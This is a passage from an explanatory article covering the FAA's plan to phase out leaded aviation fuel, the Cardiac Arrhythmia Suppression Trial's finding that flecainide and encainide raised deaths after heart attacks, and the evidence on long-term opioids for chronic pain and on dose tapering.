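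In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) describes its four phases. The first compares three candidate fuels in the same tests for knock, engine operation and effects on materials, and the FAA expects to complete it in spring 2027. The second widens their use until 2028. The third and fourth make the switch, first outside Alaska and then in Alaska, and neither has a detailed schedule yet.

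Even after a fuel is approved, each aeroplane will need at least a new placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry before using it, and some will need different ignition timing, fuel-system parts or pistons. The developers of all three fuels accept mixing with 100LL in the tank, but none currently accepts mixing with a rival unleaded fuel. As Ryan's *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (2026) explains, the country could therefore split into regional fuel markets, and a pilot might land to refuel and find only a fuel the aeroplane may not use. The FAA will test mixtures in the first phase. It does not yet know what the modifications will cost or who will pay, and it expects to publish a fuller plan in late 2027.

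Switching to unleaded aviation fuel is riskiest in Alaska, where many remote communities depend on piston aircraft for medical care and basic supplies. According to Ryan's *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas* (2026), barges deliver aviation fuel there in summer and villages store it for a year or longer. Many rural airports have only one tank, so they cannot stock both leaded and unleaded fuel while their pilots convert.

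## Heart-rhythm drugs given after heart attacks

In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to prevent sudden death. In April 1989 a randomised trial showed that two of these drugs, flecainide and encainide, more than doubled the risk of dying. About 200,000 Americans were taking them at the time. The US government had paid for the trial, which overturned a consensus among heart specialists in less than two years.

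### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

Each heartbeat begins with an electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. A heart attack cuts off blood to part of that muscle, and cells in or near the damaged area sometimes fire too early, causing an extra beat. Extra beats are common in healthy people too, but DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that heart attack survivors with more of them died at about four times the rate of other survivors.

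Many deaths after a heart attack are sudden. The ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, quiver instead of contracting, and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores the rhythm. Cardiologists suspected that a badly timed extra beat could trigger this. Several drugs removed most extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

That conclusion holds only if extra beats cause the deaths, rather than merely being a sign of the heart damage that does cause them, and if the drugs have no other important effect on the heart. Doctors already had reason to doubt it. John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, recalls in an essay for the James Lind Library that in 1979 his team found that beta blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, did little to the rhythm after a heart attack. The team lost interest in them and turned to a drug that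 did suppress extra beats. Two years later a Norwegian trial showed that a beta blocker reduced deaths.

### Approval and spread

The 1962 drug law required companies to prove that a drug worked, but the FDA still had to decide which effect they should prove. Suppression of extra heartbeats was an attractive surrogate endpoint for survival because a heart monitor could show it in a small group of patients. Proving that a drug reduced deaths would have taken thousands of patients and several years.

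Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarises the philosopher Bennett Holman's research on how the FDA decided whether to accept the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate for benefit to patients. The agency and the drug companies organised a conference led by the cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who had company support. Most of the speakers favoured the surrogate, and Morganroth cut off critical discussion several times. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although some of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee any benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is correct and does not test it.

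Flecainide went on sale in 1986 and encainide in 1987. According to Maloney (1989), in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the FDA had allowed doctors to use the drugs for immediately life-threatening rhythms, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if they judged the benefit greater than the risk. The companies marketed both drugs vigorously, and their advertisements in medical journals played down the danger that the drugs might themselves disturb the rhythm. By early 1989 the two drugs had a fifth of the market. FDA officials believed that most of the 200,000 users did not have a life-threatening condition, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

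Many doctors went beyond the label and treated patients who had no symptoms. In a survey of American cardiologists before the trial's results came out, about half of the 252 who replied said they gave drugs to patients like those in the trial, although beta blockers were their most common first choice.

So many doctors believed in the treatment that some objected to a trial that would give half its patients a placebo. CHI Health's *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, a hospital blog, reports that critics called withholding the drugs from heart attack patients with frequent extra beats malpractice. The objection assumed that the drugs saved lives, which nobody had shown. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* notes that a 1983 review of the existing trials found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. Some specialists suspected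 that the drugs caused a form of ventricular quivering that was hard to stop, according to DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999).

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began with a pilot study of about 500 patients in 1982. The pilot confirmed that flecainide, encainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats, and revealed no major toxicity. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 in the United States, Canada and Sweden.

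Patients could enter the trial only if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and showed at least six extra beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. Their hearts also had to be pumping somewhat weakly, as measured by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's summary, puts the upper limit at 55% for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% after that. The investigators excluded people whose irregular rhythm made them faint, since those patients clearly needed treatment.

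Before randomisation, every patient took a real drug during a run-in period. Doctors tried one or more of the three drugs until they found one that removed at least 80% of the patient's extra beats and 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. Patients who got worse, could not tolerate the drugs or did not respond were not randomised. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had qualified. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug that had worked or take a matching placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

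The run-in made the trial a direct test of the theory. If suppressing extra beats saves lives, the benefit should appear in people whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The run-in also favoured the drugs, because anyone a drug killed in the first days never entered the comparison. The investigators noticed more deaths in the run-in than they expected, but with no placebo group at that stage, they could not tell whether the drugs were responsible.

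The planners expected to find either a benefit or no effect. They wanted to follow 4,400 patients for three years, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths, and chose a one-sided statistical test, designed to detect only benefit. The trial's independent safety board met before enrolment started and asked for stronger proof of benefit. It also set a matching threshold for harm, which DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need.

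In September 1988 the board saw the first results, for 1,147 patients. Statisticians had labelled the groups X and Y. Three people had died suddenly in group X and 19 in group Y, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Group Y was taking the drugs, but the board did not ask which group was which. Only 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, and the board wanted to learn about long-term use, so it agreed to meet again in six months. Late reports from the clinics changed the September figures to 10 deaths in group X and 22 in group Y, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm. That correction makes the decision to wait easier to defend, although waiting could have been a worse mistake if the true gap had been as wide as it first looked.

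The difference in deaths between the drug and placebo groups grew over the winter. In April 1989 the board stopped the flecainide and encainide part of the trial, after patients had been followed for an average of ten months. In the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and deaths and cardiac arrests caused by abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as common.

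The final report in 1991 included all the delayed data and covered 1,498 patients, of whom 755 took a drug and 743 a placebo.

| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Extra cases per 1,000 on the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 | 35 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 | 48 |

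These totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. Not counting these eight, 74 per 1,000 patients died on the drugs and 34 per 1,000 on placebo. That is about 41 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months, or one for every 25 people treated. The trial was fairly small, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 18 and 63 per 1,000.

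Because moricizine was less effective at suppressing extra beats, few patients had received it, and the board let its comparison with placebo continue. This time the investigators used a placebo in the run-in as well. In the first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, against three on placebo, and the institute ended the trial in summer 1991. Starting moricizine was therefore dangerous, which adds to the suspicion that the first trial's run-in had hidden some deaths.

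### How a drug can remove extra beats and still kill

Flecainide and encainide block the channels that let sodium into heart cells. This makes it harder for an early beat to start, but it also slows every electrical signal. In a damaged heart, the slowing can lead to re-entry, in which a signal travels around a patch of scar, returns to its starting point and sets off again. The ventricle then beats very fast or loses its rhythm, which can be fatal.

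Re-entry cannot happen if the signal returns while the muscle at the starting point is still recovering from the previous contraction. The loop must therefore be longer than the distance that the signal covers during the recovery time. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, give this distance, the wavelength, as

wavelength = conduction speed × recovery time

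If a signal moves at 50 cm per second and the muscle needs a quarter of a second to recover, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, and few circuits around a scar are that long. If a drug halves the speed in the damaged area and the recovery time stays the same, a loop of just over 6 cm is long enough for the signal to keep circulating. The drug therefore suppresses most of the extra beats that can trigger an arrhythmia, but makes it easier for the remaining ones to start one.

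The trial's figures suggest that extra heartbeats mattered less than cardiologists had thought. If the risk were the number of extra beats multiplied by the chance that each would start a fatal rhythm, a drug that removed 80% of the beats but raised deaths from such rhythms 3.6 times would have made each remaining beat 18 times as likely to start one. More likely, extra beats were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs made that damage more dangerous whether or not the beats continued.

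Re-entry does not explain every death. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after another heart attack, compared with three on placebo, and flecainide weakens the heart's contractions. The investigators concluded in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown. Areas of muscle still short of blood may have contributed, because later analyses found that the drugs were especially dangerous to patients whose heart attacks had probably left such areas.

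The surrogate also failed for a drug that works differently. Lane and Tinker describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which lengthens the recovery time and so should make re-entry harder. In the trial, 5.0% of patients taking d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% of those on placebo.

### Why doctors did not see the deaths

A doctor who gave flecainide to a heart attack survivor could see the extra heartbeats disappear from the next recording. If the patient later died suddenly, the obvious explanation was the heart disease rather than the drug, because the doctor had feared such a death from the start.

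If a cardiologist treated 30 patients like those in the trial for ten months, about one would be expected to die without the drugs and about two with them. Even with the drugs, the chance of seeing no more than one death is about a third, so no doctor could have inferred a doubled death rate from so few patients.

In the trial, fainting, heart failure and non-fatal episodes of dangerous heart rhythm were about equally common in both groups, so patients who would die from the drug usually looked no different beforehand from those who would not.

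Comparing patients on flecainide with those in older studies would also have misled doctors. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reported a one-year death rate of 3.9% on placebo, which was low for heart attack survivors. Death rates in the earlier studies were higher, so doctors would have underestimated the drug's harm or missed it, and only a randomised comparison could avoid that error.

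### The lorcainide trial

A much smaller trial had pointed to the danger nine years earlier. In 1980 Hampton's team randomly assigned 95 people with suspected heart attacks to six weeks of lorcainide, a drug of the same class as flecainide, or a placebo. Lorcainide suppressed serious rhythm disturbances, the effect the team was testing for, but nine of the 48 patients on it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

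Hampton has explained why the deaths in the lorcainide trial did not worry his team. The overall death rate, about 10%, was what they had expected, the causes of death formed no pattern, and small trials often produced odd results. They had not chosen death as an outcome in advance, so good practice was to treat the finding as a hypothesis for another study, which none of them ran. The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve clots.

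The paper finally appeared in 1993, with the words "publication bias" in its title, but it still described lorcainide as an effective drug against irregular rhythms. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recalculated the results and found that chance would produce such a difference in deaths only about one time in a hundred. It also shows that the evidence of benefit was weak, because by the sixth week the team had recordings from only 24 lorcainide patients and 34 placebo patients. Patients who die leave no recordings, so a drug can look better on this measure partly because it has killed the people with the worst rhythms.

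It is uncertain whether earlier publication would have saved lives. The lorcainide trial recorded only ten deaths, so the true increase in risk could have been anything from about 20% to more than sixtyfold. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* doubts that one small trial would have shaken doctors' faith, since the researchers who ran it had put the deaths down to chance. *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) points out that doctors ignored other warnings. Reviews in 1988 and 1989 pooled earlier trials of lidocaine, a related drug given in hospital, and the 1989 review found significantly more deaths among treated patients. The lorcainide result would have strengthened those reviews. More importantly, it would have given other researchers a reason to count deaths in the 1980s, before the FDA approved flecainide based on heart recordings.

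### How many people died

Estimates of the total number of American deaths vary widely. In *Deadly Medicine*, the journalist Thomas Moore claimed that drugs of this kind killed more than 50,000 people in two years. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that, at the peak, they killed tens of thousands a year, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

In CAST, there were 41 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months, or about 49 per 1,000 a year. If all 200,000 users had faced that risk, flecainide and encainide would have killed roughly 10,000 people a year at their peak, with a plausible range of 4,000 to 15,000. That estimate is probably too high, because many users had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart. To cause 40,000 deaths a year, the two drugs would have had to kill one in five users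 annually. The largest estimates make sense only if older drugs, which had many more users, were also deadly, and no trial like CAST had tested those.

In *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) searched national statistics for deaths caused by the drugs. The rate of death from coronary heart disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990, with no temporary increase as sales of the new drugs rose and fell. The researchers calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up clearly.

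The national statistics are good evidence that the new drugs, flecainide and encainide, did not add tens of thousands of deaths a year. They are weaker evidence about rhythm drugs as a whole, because total sales did not grow when the two drugs arrived, so they were partly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would have left the death rate unchanged, however many people the whole group was killing. A few thousand deaths a year from the two new drugs would fit both the trial and the national statistics. Nobody has the data to reliably estimate how many deaths the older drugs caused.

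### Stopping the drugs, and whether doctors stopped too much

Federal officials announced the trial's results on 25 April 1989, before any medical journal had published them. Frightened patients called doctors who knew only what the newspapers had reported, and the Ohio State Medical Association drafted an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform physicians first. According to Maloney, the agencies believed that alerting doctors separately would have taken several months. At the rate seen in the trial, each month of delay would have led to about 160 deaths, even if only one user in five resembled the trial's patients.

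These two drugs were easy to give up because other drugs were available and little else depended on them, though patients had to consult a doctor before stopping. The FDA told doctors to reserve them for life-threatening rhythms, and sales of the class fell by 75%. The companies eventually withdrew encainide and moricizine. Flecainide remained in use, mainly to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, in people with otherwise healthy hearts.

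Some cardiologists now argue that doctors have applied CAST's results too broadly. Guidelines advise against flecainide for people with many kinds of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle and stable narrowing of the arteries, although CAST did not study them. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, call this overgeneralisation. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, add that most of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the past month, and that about a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries. Few patients today go without such treatment. The 1989 report itself cautioned that nobody knew whether its results applied to other patients.

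Lavalle, Trivigno and colleagues (2021) argue in *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* that excessive caution about flecainide pushed patients towards other rhythm drugs with serious side effects of their own. One study that Karakasis and colleagues review followed people with atrial fibrillation and stable artery disease for three years, and 9.1% of those on flecainide died, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on the alternatives.

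Those results came from patients whose doctors had chosen their treatment, and a doctor who worries about a patient's heart is less likely to prescribe flecainide. Researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, which cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. In another large cohort, patients with obstructed arteries died or had other serious events at 3.8 times the rate on drugs of flecainide's class as on sotalol. A randomised trial of early treatment for atrial fibrillation reported no extra harm among patients with artery disease, but only 41 of them took flecainide or a similar drug, too few to detect even the doubling of deaths seen in CAST.

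The critics are right that the trial did not show flecainide to be dangerous in every damaged heart. But their evidence that it is safe in some of them is mostly the kind that reassured doctors before 1989, and Karakasis and colleagues say it should not yet change practice. Both reviews recommend randomised trials. One now under way compares flecainide with amiodarone for restoring a normal rhythm in patients with artery disease, but it tests brief, supervised treatment, so it cannot show what happens to people who take the pills for years.

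## Opioids for chronic pain

Opioids are painkillers that act on the same receptors in the nervous system as morphine. Doctors have long used them after operations and for people dying of cancer. From the late 1980s, American doctors increasingly prescribed them for chronic pain, which lasts more than three months and can result from problems such as a bad back or worn joints. Many patients took them for years, although no placebo-controlled trial had lasted even six months.

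People who have taken opioids every day for years cannot easily stop, because the body adapts to the drug and reacts badly without it. By contrast, heart patients who had to stop taking flecainide in 1989 could usually switch drugs after a visit to the doctor. Physical dependence on opioids made it hard for patients and doctors to judge whether the drugs were still working, and it made stopping them risky.

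### The evidence in 1995

Until the 1980s most doctors avoided giving opioids for long-term pain unless the patient had cancer, because they feared tolerance and addiction. In 1986 Portenoy and Foley, two specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, challenged that caution in *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain*, a review of 38 patients maintained on opioids. Half had taken the drugs for four years or more. Twenty-four described their relief as at least acceptable and 14 as inadequate, and few had made much progress at work or in their social lives. Managing the treatment became a problem with only two patients, both of whom had abused drugs before. Portenoy and Foley concluded that opioids could be a safe and humane treatment for people with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse.

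By the same 95% standard as the rule of three, two problem cases among 38 patients are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The report had no comparison group, and it probably missed people who had stopped taking opioids because of problems with them, since Portenoy and Foley studied patients who were still on treatment. Doses were also low. Two-thirds of the patients took less than the equivalent of 20 mg of morphine a day, and only four took more than 40 mg. Thirty years later, *The evaluating prescription opioid changes in veterans (EPOCH) study* (Krebs, Clothier and colleagues, 2020) surveyed American veterans on long-term opioids and found that those taking long-acting forms averaged 106 mg a day.

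Other researchers have cited the 1986 report more than 500 times, according to *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* (2022), and critics blame it for a surge in opioid prescribing. Grelz, Midlöv and colleagues also write, in *Tapering of prescribed opioids in patients with long-term non-malignant pain (TOPIO)* (2021), that it greatly influenced prescribing. That is a lot to attribute to one small paper that gave its number of cases in the title. The paper was also a response to the lack of good treatment for many people in severe pain. But some specialists later made broader claims. *Rational Use of Opioid Analgesics in Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain*, an article for doctors, quotes Portenoy as writing that tolerance "appears to be a rare cause of failure of long-term opioid therapy".

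In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a Purdue Pharma tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. The 1962 drug law required Purdue to prove that the drug worked but did not specify how long the studies had to last. Researchers can measure pain relief within weeks, and the FDA accepted evidence of short-term relief in place of evidence of relief over years. In July 2025 the agency acknowledged that it had first approved OxyContin "without study data supporting its long term use" in many of the patient groups that later received it.

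OxyContin's original label included a statement that the drug's slow absorption was believed to make it less open to abuse. But anyone could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablet. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a federal misbranding charge for promoting OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids.

### Prescriptions and deaths

Opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, according to the current guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022). Doctors also prescribed higher doses for longer periods. In 2013–14, 5.4% of American adults, or about 13 million people, reported taking opioids for more than 90 days, according to the EPOCH researchers. Prescriptions peaked at about 255 million a year in 2012 and had fallen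 to 143 million by 2020.

Deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids also rose about fourfold between 1999 and 2010. The CDC counts overdose deaths by type of opioid, using death certificates. These are its figures, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Year | Prescription opioids | Heroin | Synthetic opioids, now mostly illicit fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3,400 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 2010 | 14,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
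| 2017 | 17,000 | 15,500 | 28,500 |
| 2023 | 13,000 | 4,000 | 72,800 |

A death involving two types of opioid is counted in both columns, so the rows do not add up to totals. Prescription opioids caused the most opioid deaths until about 2015. Heroin deaths rose fivefold between 2010 and 2017, and in 2016 deaths from illicitly made fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin, overtook those from either heroin or prescription opioids. Some of the people who died from heroin or fentanyl had started with prescribed tablets, so the later deaths are partly a result of the earlier prescribing. But most of the increase in deaths came while doctors were prescribing fewer opioids. In July 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary spoke of almost a million American deaths in the epidemic. The CDC's count for 1999 to 2023 is about 806,000, about half of them involving synthetic opioids. Deaths from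 synthetic opioids fell by more than a third in 2024.

Many people who died of prescription opioids had not been prescribed them. People keep leftover tablets, give them to relatives or sell them, and Dowell and colleagues report that 9.7 million Americans misused prescription opioids in 2019. A clinical trial follows only the people enrolled in it, so even a long and careful trial of OxyContin would have missed the harm to everyone else.

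### Tolerance, physical dependence and addiction

Opioids quieten the nerve cells that carry pain signals. Over weeks of regular use, the cells compensate by becoming more excitable, and the person develops *tolerance*, needing a higher dose to get the same pain relief. The person also becomes physically dependent on the drug. If they stop taking it, the cells are still in their excitable state, which causes withdrawal symptoms such as sweating, cramps, diarrhoea, anxiety, sleeplessness and pain.

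*Addiction* is compulsive use that continues despite harm. Doctors diagnose it as opioid use disorder by counting symptoms from a standard list, such as craving and failed attempts to cut down. Almost anyone who takes opioids daily for months becomes physically dependent, but only a minority become addicted. Opioids also make some patients more sensitive to pain. Grelz and colleagues suggest that this condition, called opioid-induced hyperalgesia, could explain why opioids stop working for some people.

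Withdrawal can make a drug look necessary when it has stopped helping. Suppose a patient's pain without any drug would be b on a scale of 0 to 10, a dose takes away an amount a, and the body's adaptation adds an amount c. Then

pain while taking the drug = b − a + c

pain soon after missing a dose = b + c

Suppose a patient's pain is 6 points without treatment and an opioid lowers it by 2. At the start of treatment, pain falls from 6 to 4. If the body then adapts to the drug in a way that raises pain by 2, pain on the drug returns to 6. It rises to 8 when the patient misses a dose and falls back to 6 after the next tablet. The drug still lowers pain by 2 however much the body has adapted, so the patient feels relief every day, although pain would also settle at 6 without the drug once the adaptation had faded.

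Long-term opioid use can add to a patient's pain, but in many patients the added pain may be smaller than the relief, so the drug still helps somewhat. A missed dose won't show a patient whether this is true. The patient would have to stay off the drug until the added pain had gone, which is hard. Benjamin Srivastava, a physician interviewed by The Hospitalist, expects acute withdrawal to pass within one or two weeks but suspects that a longer form may follow. *Pharmacological Strategies to Decrease Long-Term Prescription Opioid Use* (Ellerbroek, Kalkman and colleagues, 2024) notes that many patients keep taking opioids even though they want to stop, because stopping causes withdrawal and can temporarily worsen their pain.

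### How much opioids help, and for how long

Reviewers for the 2022 CDC guideline pooled trials lasting one to six months and found that opioids reduced pain by an average of 0.79 points more than placebo on a 10-point scale. They found no placebo-controlled trials that lasted six months or more. Most placebo-controlled trials lasted less than six weeks, according to Dowell and colleagues.

*Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a meta-analysis published in July 2026, groups trials of opioids for osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain by length. In eight trials that averaged less than three weeks, with a total of 1,700 people, patients on opioids were 1.42 times as likely as the comparison group to get meaningful relief. About a third of the comparison group also got meaningful relief, so doctors would need to treat about seven people for one to benefit.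 In three trials averaging seven weeks, with a total of 900 people, the ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.30), showing no clear benefit. In the longest trials, meaningful relief tended to be less common on opioids than in the comparison group.

Tolerance would produce these differences between short and long trials, but they were only just statistically significant, and the trials may also have differed in their patients and comparison treatments. The CDC's reviewers, who had many more trials, found a small average benefit beyond the first month. Opioids therefore probably help some people for longer than a few weeks, but no placebo-controlled trial has shown that they help for years.

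The best test of opioids over a full year is the SPACE trial, which compared them with other painkillers instead of a placebo. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) report it in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*. They recruited 240 patients from Veterans Affairs primary care clinics between June 2013 and December 2015. All had moderate to severe chronic back pain, or hip or knee pain from osteoarthritis. They were randomly assigned to opioid or non-opioid drugs, which staff then adjusted in steps for each patient. The opioid group started with fast-acting morphine, oxycodone or hydrocodone, and the other group with paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen.

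After 12 months, pain interfered with daily life about equally in both groups, at 3.4 points out of 10 on opioids and 3.3 on the other drugs. Pain was slightly worse on opioids, at 4.0 against 3.5. The investigators had treated one point as the smallest difference that matters, and NEJM Journal Watch calls the clinical significance of the difference in pain borderline. Patients on opioids had twice as many medication-related symptoms, averaging 1.8 against 0.9. According to David Slawson, who summarised the trial for family doctors, 19% of the opioid group dropped out because of such symptoms, compared with 8% of the other group.

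Patients in SPACE knew which drugs they were taking and rated their own pain. If they expected opioids to be stronger, as many people do, their ratings should have favoured opioids, so this bias is unlikely to explain why opioids did no better. About 11% of the non-opioid group received tramadol, a weak opioid, which may have narrowed the difference a little. The more important limit is that the investigators excluded people already on long-term opioid therapy. SPACE is strong evidence against starting opioids for these kinds of pain, but it did not test what happens when people stop taking them after years of use.

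### The studies that the FDA ordered

In 2013 the FDA told the makers of long-acting opioids to measure the risks of long-term use. It published the main results on 31 July 2025, when it ordered new labels for all opioid painkillers.

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers studying addiction recruited patients who had recently begun long-term opioid use and questioned them several times over a year. They followed two overlapping groups, of 978 and 1,244 people, and counted only new problems. Other researchers studied overdoses using insurance records and the national register of deaths, following about 220,000 people who began long-term use between 2006 and 2016.

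| Outcome | Share of patients | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: taking the drug for treatment, but not as directed | about 22% | 1 year |
| Abuse: taking it for its psychological effect | about 9% | 1 year |
| Addiction, by the standard list of symptoms | 3–6% | 1 year |
| Addiction, leaving out most symptoms that patients put down to pain | 1–2% | 1 year |
| Overdose, fatal or not | 1.5–4% | 5 years |

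The study reports two rates of addiction because pain can cause some of the same behavior. A patient whose pain gets worse may take more tablets than prescribed, which counts as a symptom on the standard list. When the researchers counted most symptoms only if the patient gave a reason other than pain, the rate fell by more than half. Some patients who appear addicted on the standard list may therefore have badly treated pain instead, although a patient can have both.

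Around 1.5% of patients in each of the three private health plans overdosed within five years, compared with 4.1% of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 17% of first overdoses were fatal, so roughly 3 to 7 of every 1,000 patients died of a first overdose within five years. Overdoses accumulated steadily over that period, and patients who had got through the first year safely were still at risk in the fifth.

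These figures could be too low or too high. The researchers lost track of about 80% of the patients within five years, mostly because people changed insurance. They excluded anyone with a recent overdose and could not count overdoses that a bystander reversed at home. But some overdoses happened after patients had stopped the prescribed drug and involved heroin or illicit fentanyl. The study also had no comparison group of similar patients who took no opioids, so it cannot show how many overdoses the prescriptions caused.

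SPACE could not have settled whether opioids were safe. Its investigators detected no deaths, but at an overdose risk of 0.3 to 0.8% a year, there was a roughly 37% to 70% chance that none of the 120 people taking opioids for a year would overdose.

On the new labels, the FDA removed the phrase "extended treatment period" from the approved uses because doctors could take it to mean that opioids had been tested over an unlimited time. It also strengthened the warnings that risk increases with the dose and does not go away.

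The FDA had also ordered a randomised trial to find out whether opioids still relieve pain after long use. Under the design it presented to outside advisers in April 2023, every patient would start on an opioid, and those who did well would be randomly assigned to stay on it or move gradually to a placebo. Several advisers doubted that this would answer the question. Any withdrawal pain in the placebo group would make the opioid look more effective than it is, just as pain after a missed dose can mislead a patient about how well the drug works. In July 2025, nearly 30 years after OxyContin was approved, the trial was unfinished, and the FDA said it would monitor progress closely.

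### Bringing the dose down

In 2016 the CDC published its first guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to start fewer patients on them, keep doses low, and consider reducing the dose (*tapering*) where the benefits no longer outweighed the harms. The advice was voluntary, but others turned it into rules. About half the states passed laws limiting first prescriptions for short-term pain to a week or less, and many insurers and pharmacies set similar limits. The Hospitalist reports that some health systems and states also set dose limits and applied them with few exceptions, whatever the risk to the individual patient.

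Researchers at the University of California, Davis examined what happened to patients whose opioid doses were reduced. According to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021), they used insurance records of 113,618 people who had been on a stable daily dose of at least 50 mg of morphine or its equivalent for a year. They counted a dose reduction of at least 15% as a taper. Physician's Weekly reports 9.3 overdose events per 100 patients per year after a taper began, compared with 5.5 without one, a ratio of 1.68. Mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and severe depression, were 2.28 times as common. The study's abstract, *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, adds that faster reductions were associated with higher rates of both.

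The overdose figure includes hospital visits for drug withdrawal and alcohol intoxication, so part of the increase may be withdrawal, which is harmful but distinct from overdose.

*Patient outcomes after opioid dose reduction among patients with chronic opioid therapy*, a study of Medicaid patients in Oregon, found that patients who stopped or reduced their opioids had a 38 to 64% lower risk of overdose than patients whose dose stayed the same or rose. But the risk of suicide was 3.6 times as high among those who stopped abruptly and 4.5 times as high among those who tapered to zero. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were few suicidal events. The study found no clear increase among patients whose dose fell without reaching zero. Among patients who overdosed, those who had stopped abruptly were more likely than others to have taken heroin.

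Withdrawal and returning pain after a dose reduction may lead people to despair or to use street drugs. Tolerance also fades within weeks, so a person who goes back to an old dose can die of an amount they once tolerated.

The risk of stopping opioids seems to depend heavily on how long the patient has taken them. Drug Policy Facts quotes a paper on Veterans Health Administration patients in which stopping was associated with 1.7 times the risk of death from suicide or overdose for those who had taken opioids for a month or less, and 6.8 times for those who had taken them for more than 400 days. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (2025), which studied people who had just begun long-term use at high doses, found fewer overdoses in the following year among those who started to taper within three months. Both results fit with physical dependence, since a body that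 has adapted to opioids for years has more to readjust when they are withdrawn.

The broadest summary so far is a conference abstract in Pagé's *Book of Posters* (2025). Dalraj Dhillon and colleagues combined 15 observational studies covering 826,726 people and compared those who tapered their opioids with those whose dose stayed stable or rose.

| Outcome after tapering | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
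|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.78 | 1.15–2.73 |
| Mental health crisis | 1.58 | 1.29–1.95 |
| Emergency department visit | 1.33 | 1.05–1.70 |
| Admission to hospital | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Opioid overdose | 1.09 | 0.79–1.50 |

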